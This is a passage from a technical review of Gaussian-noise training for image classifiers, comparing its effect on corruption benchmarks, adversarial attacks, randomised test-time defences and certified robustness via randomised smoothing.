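| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 43.6% | 43.7% |
| Gaussian, five values of σ | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Stylised | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Related adversarial noise and stylised | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Training with Gaussian noise beats AugMix by about one point on the full benchmark but trails it by more than three points when the noise corruptions are excluded. Rusak and colleagues point out that one of AugMix's operations, which reduces the number of colour levels, produces images that look like JPEG compression. This overlap can't explain AugMix's lead, because the noise-trained network does slightly better on JPEG compression (62% against 60%). AugMix leads mainly on contrast, motion blur and zoom blur.

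Varying the noise strength worked very well against other types of noise but helped less against corruptions such as blur and weather (45.2% compared with 47.1%). The best setting for noise is therefore not the best for other corruptions.

Noise and stylised training also complement each other. A ResNet-50 trained with both Gaussian noise and stylised images reached 57% on fog and 53% on contrast, compared with 44% and 39% for Gaussian noise alone. It averaged about 50.5% over the twelve non-noise corruption types, the same level as AugMix.

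### The similarity objection

A method can improve on corruptions that were absent from its training and still owe the improvement to images that closely resemble them. In 2021, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed a way to measure this resemblance:

1. Take a network with ordinary training and use the values in its last hidden layer as a description of each image.
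2. Apply an alteration t, such as a blur, to a sample of images and average the resulting change in their descriptions. Call this average f(t).
3. Draw many random training alterations a and find the one closest to the average version of the test corruption c.

distance = minₐ ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖

They use the closest alteration rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

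Mintun and colleagues then compared 512 combinations of common alterations on CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so models usually made fewer errors when their training images were more similar to the corrupted ones. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise inside a square, was close to the noise corruptions and to glass blur. Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels at random, so it acts much like noise. The 13-point gain in Ford and colleagues' table is therefore weak evidence that noise training helps with blur.

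To test the objection, Mintun and colleagues generated 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training would make about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C. The new benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (with a bar over the C), includes cloud-like noise, sparkles, checkerboards and ripples. The table shows error rates.

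| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C̄ error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Related adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| Stylised | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1, while AugMix kept more than half of its advantage. On the CIFAR-10 version of the new benchmark, Patch Gaussian still reduced the average error from 27.1% to 23.8%, but all of that improvement came from one corruption, which scatters dark pixels over the image much like the pepper in salt-and-pepper noise. The error on that corruption fell from 42.9% to 9.0%, while the average error on the other nine went from 25.4% to 25.5%.

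Adversarial noise training did better, though its network also came from a different training set-up. Its large gains on scattered dark pixels and regular stripes outweighed its losses on smooth, cloud-like noise. For example, the error fell from 79.0% to 63.7% on single-frequency stripes and rose from 71.7% to 75.5% on plasma noise.

An experiment on handwritten digits also supports the objection. Mu and Gilmer (2019) chose the 15 corruptions in their *MNIST-C* benchmark from a pool of 31, which included noise, blur, fog, rotation and superimposed lines. They fine-tuned a network on 30 of the 31 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each corruption. Average accuracy on the left-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Training on all 31 raised average accuracy to 98.0%.

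This small gain is surprising because the pool contains similar corruptions, such as Gaussian and defocus blur. If similarity were enough for robustness to transfer, some of the left-out corruptions should have been easy. But an average over 31 corruptions can hide large gains on a few, and the pool also includes corruptions that are not similar to any others.

### How much of the benefit survives?

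Rusak and colleagues' results on non-noise corruptions are the best evidence that noise training helps more broadly. Similarity to noise could explain some of these results, since glass blur shuffles pixels, and pixelation and JPEG compression also change an image at a fine scale. But average accuracy on the other nine non-noise corruptions still rises from about 42.6% to 45.8%, a smaller gain than the headline figures.

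Much of the remaining gain comes from defocus, motion and zoom blur. Blur smooths an image and noise makes it grainy, but both destroy fine texture, so a network that depends less on texture should cope better with both. Mintun and colleagues measure the distance between alterations by their effect inside a network, not by their appearance, so blur and noise could in principle count as partly similar. If so, similarity and reduced reliance on texture would describe the same effect. Both imply that noise training should do little against corruptions that leave fine detail usable.

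Results on CIFAR-10 depend strongly on the recipe. The drop in Ford and colleagues' experiment came from training with noise on every image. In Kireev and colleagues' comparison, this also lowered the non-noise average slightly, while adding noise to half of the images raised it by almost four points. The recipe mattered less on ImageNet. For Inception v3 on the stored files, Ford and colleagues' training from scratch raised the non-noise average by 4.0 points, and Rusak and colleagues' fine-tuning raised it by 4.9.

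Gaussian noise did surprisingly well on MNIST-C. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a small network with σ = 0.5, which raised its average accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%. The thirteen non-noise types rose from 85.3% to 91.5%:

| MNIST-C corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 50% | 91% |
| Brightness | 88% | 98% |
| Zigzag lines | 86% | 96% |
| Edges only | 72% | 78% |
| Rotation | 92% | 93% |
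| Translation | 57% | 56% |

Accuracy on foggy digits improved by 41 points, although the same kind of training lowered accuracy on foggy photographs. A likely reason is that the digits have plain black backgrounds. A network with ordinary training never sees anything in those areas, and noise teaches it to tolerate faint clutter there. In a photograph, fog mainly weakens outlines in a scene already full of detail.

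This result limits what the leave-one-out experiment can prove. Training on noise alone removed 42% of the errors in Rusak and colleagues' test, while training on 30 corruptions removed only about 14% of the errors on the one left out. The comparison is rough because the networks and corruption sets differ. Fog also accounts for nearly half of the noise-trained network's gain. Still, the benefit evidently depends on more than the range of corruptions used in training, and the effect of one noise can depend on the kind of image. Accuracy did not improve on translated images, in which the digit is moved but otherwise unchanged.

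### Newer and larger networks

Deeper networks can do as well on non-noise corruptions without being trained on noise. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ResNet-152 scored 47.9% on these corruptions, compared with 47.1% for the noise-trained ResNet-50. The ResNet-152 still scored lower on the full benchmark (45.0% against 49.4%) because it was weak on noise.

Improvements from architecture and data also seem to carry over better to unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues found that a small vision transformer had an error of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on the dissimilar corruptions. A large convolutional network trained on loosely labelled images had errors of 38.1% and 39.2%. In contrast, the advantage from Patch Gaussian shrank sharply on the dissimilar corruptions.

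*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for mean corruption error, where lower is better. ConvNeXt, in the last row, is a convolutional network from 2022. The modern recipes include stronger image alterations and better optimisation.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-C̄ mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary recipe | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
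| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 84.0% | 53.6 | 53.1 |

Rusak and colleagues reduced ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 77 to 64 by fine-tuning with noise at σ = 0.5. A modern training recipe brings ResNet-50 close to the same mCE, with clean accuracy almost five points higher and a similar improvement on the dissimilar corruptions. ConvNeXt-base does much better than either, partly because it makes fewer errors on clean images. Yang and colleagues did not include a noise-trained network, so their results don't show whether noise training would improve these newer models further.

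Pretrained networks also differ greatly in robustness after identical fine-tuning. In *uTHCD-C*, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) fine-tuned nine ImageNet-pretrained networks on handwritten Tamil characters without adding noise, then tested them on ten corruptions, including three types of noise and thinned pen strokes. They set the corruption error of VGG16, an older network, to 1. On that scale, ConvNeXt had an error of 0.75 and the transformer Swin 0.83, while two very small networks, ShuffleNet and MnasNet, had errors of 1.55 and 1.85. For a new task, the choice of pretrained network can therefore matter at least as much as the choice of augmentation.

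### Does noise still add anything to them?

Two studies from 2026 tested pretrained vision transformers and got conflicting results. Fadhilah, Warsito and Faridah (*Enhanced Robustness in Image Classification through DistortionMix*, 2026) fine-tuned 17 ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10. In each epoch, about 10% of the images received Gaussian noise (σ = 0.05), another 10% salt-and-pepper noise (p = 0.01), and another 10% a contrast change. The table gives average accuracy on 19 corruption types at the highest severity.

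| Network | Ordinary fine-tuning | With noise and contrast changes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.1% | 74.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 67.6% | 80.8% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 66.8% | 68.8% |
| Vision transformer, small | 79.2% | 82.8% |
| Vision transformer, base | 83.1% | 89.4% |

The transformers started far ahead of ResNet-18 and gained fewer points. But the larger transformer's errors fell by 38%, compared with 32% for ResNet-18, so the mixture still helped despite pretraining.

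It is unclear how much of this comes from noise, because Fadhilah and colleagues did not test noise without the contrast changes. Their training mixture also contains three of the corruption types in the test, including contrast, on which training with noise alone often lowers accuracy. ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 89.4% to 92.5%, an unusually large improvement for this kind of training, which suggests that the ordinary model it was compared with was poorly trained. The paper also gives conflicting numbers of epochs. Poor training of the ordinary model is less of a concern for the transformers, whose clean accuracy rose by about half a point or less.

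*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) compares training on noise with training on blur. It starts from ViT-B/16, a transformer pretrained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies on 10,000 images with one of three levels of Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur. Noise training improved accuracy on new noisy images but had little or no effect on blurred ones, and blur training did little for noisy images.

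This result is expected under the similarity objection, and it differs from the eight-point gain on defocus blur for Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50. The transformer may already have depended less on fine texture, so noise training had less to change. The smaller training set could also be responsible, since Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned on the full ImageNet training set for 30 to 90 epochs. Training both architectures with the same noise and data could separate these explanations.

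Pretraining on even larger collections doesn't remove the problem. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns to match images with captions. It can classify a picture by comparing it with short text prompts, such as "a photo of a dog", without training on those classes. *Uniformity First* (2025) tests a CLIP model trained on LAION, a huge set of captioned images from the web, and finds that its accuracy drops on ImageNet-C. Neither averaging over 80 differently worded prompts nor naming the corruption in the prompt restores the lost accuracy.

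*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) traced CLIP's loss of accuracy on corrupted images to its embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents images. As a corruption becomes more severe, the embeddings of different images move closer together, both within each class and between classes. Accuracy falls as the differences between classes shrink. The paper's analysis suggests that the image encoder records the corruption, which dilutes the information about the object.

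Noise training might counteract this by rewarding the encoder for giving clean and noisy versions of an image the same label. But fine-tuning CLIP on a fixed set of classes could also weaken its ability to recognise others, a problem that doesn't arise for an ordinary ImageNet classifier. *Mint* and *Uniformity First* instead use test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model to the corrupted images it receives after training.

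## Does noise training protect against adversarial examples?

Noise training gives a network some protection against adversarial examples, but much less than adversarial training does. Fog, blur and sensor noise don't depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker looks for the change that does the most harm. Robustness to random noise and robustness to attacks are still related, because a classifier that sometimes fails on random noise usually also misclassifies some images that are very close to the clean one.

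### From random errors to nearby errors

Ford and colleagues begin with a linear classifier. All its errors lie on the far side of a flat boundary, in a region that mathematicians call a half-space. Let d be the distance from a clean image to this boundary. Gaussian noise moves the image in thousands of directions at once, but only the movement straight towards the boundary matters, and that is a single normal random number with standard deviation σ. The classifier gets the noisy image wrong when this number exceeds d. Its error rate on noisy copies is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. Solving for the distance gives

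d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose a classifier of CIFAR-10 images is wrong on 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over all 3,072 values alters each by about one step on the 0–255 scale.

The length of the noise depends on the number of pixels, even though that number does not appear in the formula. If an image had only three values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. The large gap between random and deliberate errors is therefore to be expected in a linear classifier with thousands of inputs.

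The formula also implies that reducing errors on noise is a slow way to push the nearest error further off:

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.0001% | 0.48 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

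Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the formula may not hold for them. To test whether it does, Ford and colleagues found the noise strength at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies of an image, then used an adversarial attack to search for the nearest error. They did this for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. For most images, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

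For individual images, the distance to the nearest error can still differ a good deal from the prediction. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest image classified as a miniature poodle is 0.25 away, and an attack found one at 0.19. But an attack allowed to target any wrong class found an error only 0.024 away.

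### A bound for any classifier

A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. Take noisy copies of an image, drawn from N(x₀, σ²I), and let μ be the share that the classifier gets wrong. If μ is below one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The right-hand side is the half-space formula again. Half-spaces reach the bound exactly, so no other error region of the same probability can be farther from the typical noisy copy. In the example above, half of the noisy copies must have an error within a distance of 0.23, whatever the classifier.

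The theorem does not guarantee an error this close to the clean image. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length very close to 5.54, and about 1% of noisy copies land beyond 5.71. The typical noisy copy is then about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. This classifier would be very hard to attack at the clean image despite its 1% error rate on noisy copies.

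Real networks evidently don't look like this, but that is an experimental finding that doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem therefore proves the claim in Ford and colleagues' title, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, only for noisy images, and the evidence for clean images is experimental.

### What noise training achieves

If the half-space picture is roughly right, noise training should move errors away from clean images. Ford and colleagues found that both noise training and adversarial training increased the distance to a network's nearest error and the amount of noise it could tolerate. Noise training had more effect on noise tolerance, while adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

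One obstacle is that networks trained with noise still make errors on new noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.15 that reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. For another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 0.1% under noise. By the half-space formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

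Rusak and colleagues tested their fine-tuned ResNet-50 against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2 attack could change the image as a whole by a Euclidean length of at most about 0.12. The ℓ∞ attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of a step on the 0–255 scale.

| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
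| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Gaussian noise training raised accuracy by eight points against the ℓ2 attack and ten against the ℓ∞ attack, with no loss of clean accuracy. The gain is probably real, because the network has no randomness at test time that could interfere with an attack, and doubling the number of attack steps from 100 to 200 made no significant difference.

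But these attacks are tiny. Tests of adversarially trained ImageNet networks often allow changes of 2/255 or 4/255 per value, which is 8 or 16 times as much. A network whose accuracy falls from 75.3% to 28.1% at 0.001 would probably get almost nothing right at those sizes. The adversarially trained network lost only two points under either attack, although it started almost 15 points lower. Rusak and colleagues ran this test only to check that noise training had not made the network easier to attack, and the results support little more than that conclusion.

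### Average case and worst case

The two methods differ in what they do with the possible changes δ to an image:

noise training: min_θ E_δ [ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

adversarial training: min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Noise training lowers the average loss over random changes, so a rare direction in which the loss is very high contributes little. Adversarial training looks for that direction. The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

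1. Start from the clean image or a random point within the size limit ε.
2. Calculate how the loss changes with each pixel value.
3. Change the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change exceeds the limit, bring it back within the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train the network on the result with the original label.

When the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is limited to a small ε, the worst-case loss is about L(x) + ε‖∇L‖, so adversarial training penalises the input gradient directly. Under Gaussian noise, the gradient term averages to zero and only the weaker curvature effects remain.

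Gaussian noise shifts a linear score w·x by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖. In an image with N values, the noise has length σ√N, and an attack of the same length can shift the score by σ√N‖w‖. That is √N times as much, or about 55 times on a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times on a 224 × 224 colour image. An attack of length σ therefore shifts the score about as much as noise that is √N times as long.

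Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise training learns a harmful noise distribution but still draws from it at random. It made the network far more tolerant of learned noise than Gaussian training did, but accuracy rose by only about one point under the ℓ2 attack and about half a point under the ℓ∞ attack. Training on a more harmful distribution evidently doesn't replace searching for harmful perturbations around each image.

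### Does adversarial training help against corruptions?

Noise training helps a little against attacks, but early results conflicted on whether adversarial training helps against random corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network averaged 80.9% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary network and 81.2% for one trained on noise with σ up to 0.1. The adversarially trained network did better than the noise-trained one on every type of blur. Both lost accuracy on fog and contrast, but the adversarially trained network lost less.

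Rusak and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet-C. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 29.1% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary network. A ResNet-152 with adversarial training and added denoising layers had 35.0%, compared with 45.0% for the ordinary version. Accuracy fell most on fog and contrast, with the ResNet-152 dropping from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% on contrast. The ResNet-50 improved on a few corruptions that damage fine detail, such as pixelation, where its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 53.4%.

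Kireev and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the attack radius ε used in adversarial training. Earlier studies used published networks trained to resist fairly large attacks, without adjusting the radius for corruptions. On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training at the usual radius of 8/255 gave 73.8% accuracy on corrupted images, slightly below ordinary training, while a radius of 1/255 gave 82.7%. A large radius lowers accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it.

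The next table compares their best settings for each method on CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100).

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

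Training with Gaussian noise on half of the images does better than either form of adversarial training on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-100-C. Kireev and colleagues show these scores only for illustration, because the training noise overlaps with the three noise types in the test. This overlap probably matters a lot. On CIFAR-10-C, the noise-trained network's lead over ℓ2 adversarial training could come entirely from those three types if it scored 8 points higher on each. On ImageNet-100-C, it would have to score 34 points higher on each. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained about 31 points on those types from noise training.

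Small-radius adversarial training is a reasonable choice against unknown corruptions on CIFAR-10, but it gains less than one point on ImageNet-100. It also avoids σ-overfitting, which is overfitting to the noise level used in training, because it covers the whole ball around an image and not just a shell.

The best ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, and the best noise strength for the half-batch recipe was also σ = 0.1. The noise is 55 times as long as the adversarial change, but by the linear calculation above, the two should shift a score by similar amounts. The match may be partly luck, since Kireev and colleagues tried only a handful of values, but it fits the half-space picture. The match also makes it less surprising that training against such tiny changes helps with corruptions that alter an image far more.

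Handwritten digits are an exception. Ford and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and found it less accurate than an ordinary network on images with random noise. Its accuracy was 78.2% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for the ordinary network, and 27.5% under pepper noise with p = 0.2, against 81.4%. Digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network can resist small changes by using a threshold to set every pixel back to black or white. This doesn't correct pixels that noise has turned from white to black.

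### Attacks that change a few pixels

The adversarial counterpart of salt-and-pepper noise is the few-pixel, or ℓ0, attack, which can change at most k pixels but can set each to any value. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports the accuracy of several networks under four such attacks. The table shows the lowest of the four accuracies for each network, with k = 15 on MNIST and k = 10 on CIFAR-10.

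| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 34.0% | 13.8% |
| Adversarial, few-pixel | 39.8% | 46.0% |

Changing ten pixels, or 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, makes the ordinary network misclassify almost every picture. Training against other types of attack gives little protection against this one. The MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks fails completely, which is consistent with its weakness to pepper noise.

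Training on random pixel changes is unlikely to help much, because random noise rarely hits a harmful combination of pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) illustrates this with a simplified model in which 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs ten useful ones among them. A random choice of 20 succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries. A search that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only the swaps that help needs about 300 steps. Salt-and-pepper training uses random choices of pixels, so a network can become very robust to that noise and still be vulnerable to the search.

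Networks built to resist attacks don't always handle random pixel changes better than other networks. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) swapped pixel values at random in CIFAR-10 images. At some swap rates, a small network with a penalty on large weights did better than an adversarially trained one.

In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) ran the experiment closest to salt-and-pepper training. They erased randomly chosen values by setting them to 0, which is mid-grey on their pixel scale of −1 to 1, instead of making them black or white. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, choosing a new share of values to erase, between 0 and 100%, for each image. With 90% of the values missing, the CIFAR-10 network classified 83.0% of images correctly, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary network on complete images.

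Hosseini and colleagues also erased values at test time and attacked up to 3% of the pixels. The network was more robust when they erased a larger share of the values. When they averaged the network's answers over ten randomly erased versions of each input and rejected inputs with very uncertain answers, accuracy at high erasure rates was about the same with or without an attack. One reason is that if the program erases 90% of the values, only about a tenth of the attacker's changes reach the network.

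These results don't show that training on pixel noise is enough, because the defence also erases values during testing. The attack may also have been too weak. It used PGD, which relies on gradients, and a gradient describes the effect of small changes, not of moving a pixel across its whole range. For example, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network had 96.0% accuracy under one 15-pixel attack, which treats the decision boundary as flat, and 0.0% under another.

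Researchers now usually measure few-pixel robustness with sparse-AutoAttack, which runs two gradient-based attacks and one random search and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows why one attack was not enough. Two CIFAR-10 networks trained against the gradient-based attack resisted it on 75–84% of test images, but resisted the random search on only 35–61%. The paper's own attack uses gradients to suggest pixels and keeps a change only if the loss improves. In 17 of 18 tests, it was stronger than the full set of attacks or within one point of it. Results from 2019 that used only PGD are best read as upper limits on robustness.

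### Noise kept at test time

Some defences, such as that of Hosseini and colleagues, add random noise whenever the network classifies an image. The gradient calculated under one random draw may point in the wrong direction for the next, so an ordinary PGD attack wastes many of its steps. The network then looks more robust, although the images it misclassifies may be as close to the originals as before.

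In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe how to attack such a network. The attacker aims at the average output over the random transformations t, and uses the fact that

∇ E_t[f(t(x))] = E_t[∇ f(t(x))]

In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacking program draws several values of the noise at each step, calculates a gradient for each and follows the average. Averaging 25 independent draws shrinks the random part of the gradient to a fifth of its size. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) notes that research on random defences has come to require checks for hidden gradients.

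Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) show in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* how much the choice of attack can matter. They studied parametric noise injection, which adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns its strength. They adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without this noise. The table gives results for noise on the weights, with one learned strength per layer.

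| Size limit and network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with 25 averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, no noise | 82.9% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 2/255, noise | 83.2% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4/255, no noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| 4/255, noise | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add five to ten points of robustness. When the attack averages over the noise, the noisy networks do worse than the plain ones. Averaging makes no difference to a network without noise. The pattern was the same for the other versions of the noise that Popovic and colleagues tested, and for a vision transformer on all 1,000 classes.

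The defence had shown none of the warning signs on a widely used checklist, such as random sampling finding errors that a gradient attack misses, so passing the checklist doesn't rule out hidden gradients. Ford and colleagues suggest another quick check, which is to measure accuracy under Gaussian noise. They tested six kinds of published defence, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had already failed against better attacks, and none improved accuracy on noise. The check can expose a bad defence, but a noise-trained network passes it easily and is still open to attack.

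An averaging attack isn't a perfect test either. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) points out that EOT may not defeat every kind of randomness, and cites work by Pinot and colleagues in which added randomness improved robustness. Randomness can also be part of a sound defence if the model takes a majority vote over many noisy copies and there is a proof that the result is robust. A random defence without such a proof should at least survive an averaging attack.

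This matters for a recent study inspired by the brain, where nerve cells respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same thing. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, asked whether noise works better when it has the right structure. They took a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, and proceeded as follows:

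1. Feed the network clean images and altered versions, such as attacked or blurred ones.
2. Record how the signals in one hidden layer change, and calculate the covariance of the changes, which describes which signals vary together.
3. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, in training and testing.
4. Freeze the weights up to that layer and retrain the later ones on clean images.

The noise is then strongest in the directions the alteration moves the signals, and the later layers learn to ignore those directions. The comparison used independent noise with the same total variance. The next table gives accuracy under ℓ∞-type attacks of strength 0.16. AutoPGD is a self-adjusting form of PGD, and Square Attack is a random search that needs no gradients.

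| Attack | Structured noise | Independent noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 9% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 59% | 6% |

Structured noise was also better in a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 at the best noise strengths. Using the network's response to images with Gaussian noise to shape the noise, instead of using attacks, gave similar protection (69% compared with 72% under a weak AutoPGD attack, and 33% compared with 25% under a strong one).

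Preble and colleagues report no attack that averages gradients over the noise, so it is unclear how much of this protection is real. Square Attack doesn't resolve this, because it keeps a change when the loss gets worse for the network, and random noise disturbs that comparison too. Popovic and colleagues' results suggest the figures would fall under an averaging attack, though the two methods differ enough that the size of the fall is hard to guess. Even under the attacks Preble and colleagues used, adversarial training did better, with 74% accuracy against 57% under PGD at strength 0.1. At low to medium attack strengths, adding plain Gaussian noise to the input during training and testing also generally beat structured noise in the hidden layer.

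The results on ordinary image damage don't have this problem, because they involve no attack that the noise could disrupt. With noise shaped by motion blur, accuracy on strongly blurred images was 64%, compared with 29% for independent noise and 30% for no noise. But noise shaped by one type of damage usually gave little or no protection against another, except between similar types such as Gaussian and impulse noise.

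## How can noise training lead to a provable guarantee?

Noise training can lead to a provable guarantee if the classifier also receives noise at test time. In randomised smoothing, the standard method, a program classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the majority class. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image below a certain Euclidean length can alter the result. The guarantee covers every attack within that length, including averaging attacks like those that defeated earlier random defences.

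Lecuyer and colleagues introduced this kind of guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy adds noise to statistics about a database so that no single record noticeably affects them. The paper applied the same mathematics to pixels and produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but its formula gave much smaller radii than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the votes alone.

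### From votes to a radius

Let f be the base classifier, an ordinary network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + n) = c), with n drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Train f on images with Gaussian noise of strength σ.
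2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the test image and note the most common class.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
4. From the count, calculate p_A, a lower bound on the true probability of the class that is valid with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p_A is above ½, return the class and the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 3 needs fresh copies because a class chosen for its high count in one sample tends to look more probable in that sample than it is.

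Suppose σ = 0.5 and about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes are for "frog". Then p_A is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16, so g also labels every image within a distance of 1.16 "frog". Within that distance, an attacker could turn a single value from black to white, or change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about five steps on the 0–255 scale.

The guarantee applies only to g, so f may misclassify individual images inside the radius. Because g's label can still be wrong, researchers report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

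### Why the formula holds

When an attacker moves an image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The class had at least a share p_A of the original cloud, and the proof has to find the smallest share it could have of the moved one. Cohen and colleagues use an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart. The worst possible base classifier turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original image. The attack moves the image ‖δ‖ closer to that boundary, so the class keeps at least this share of the votes:

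Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

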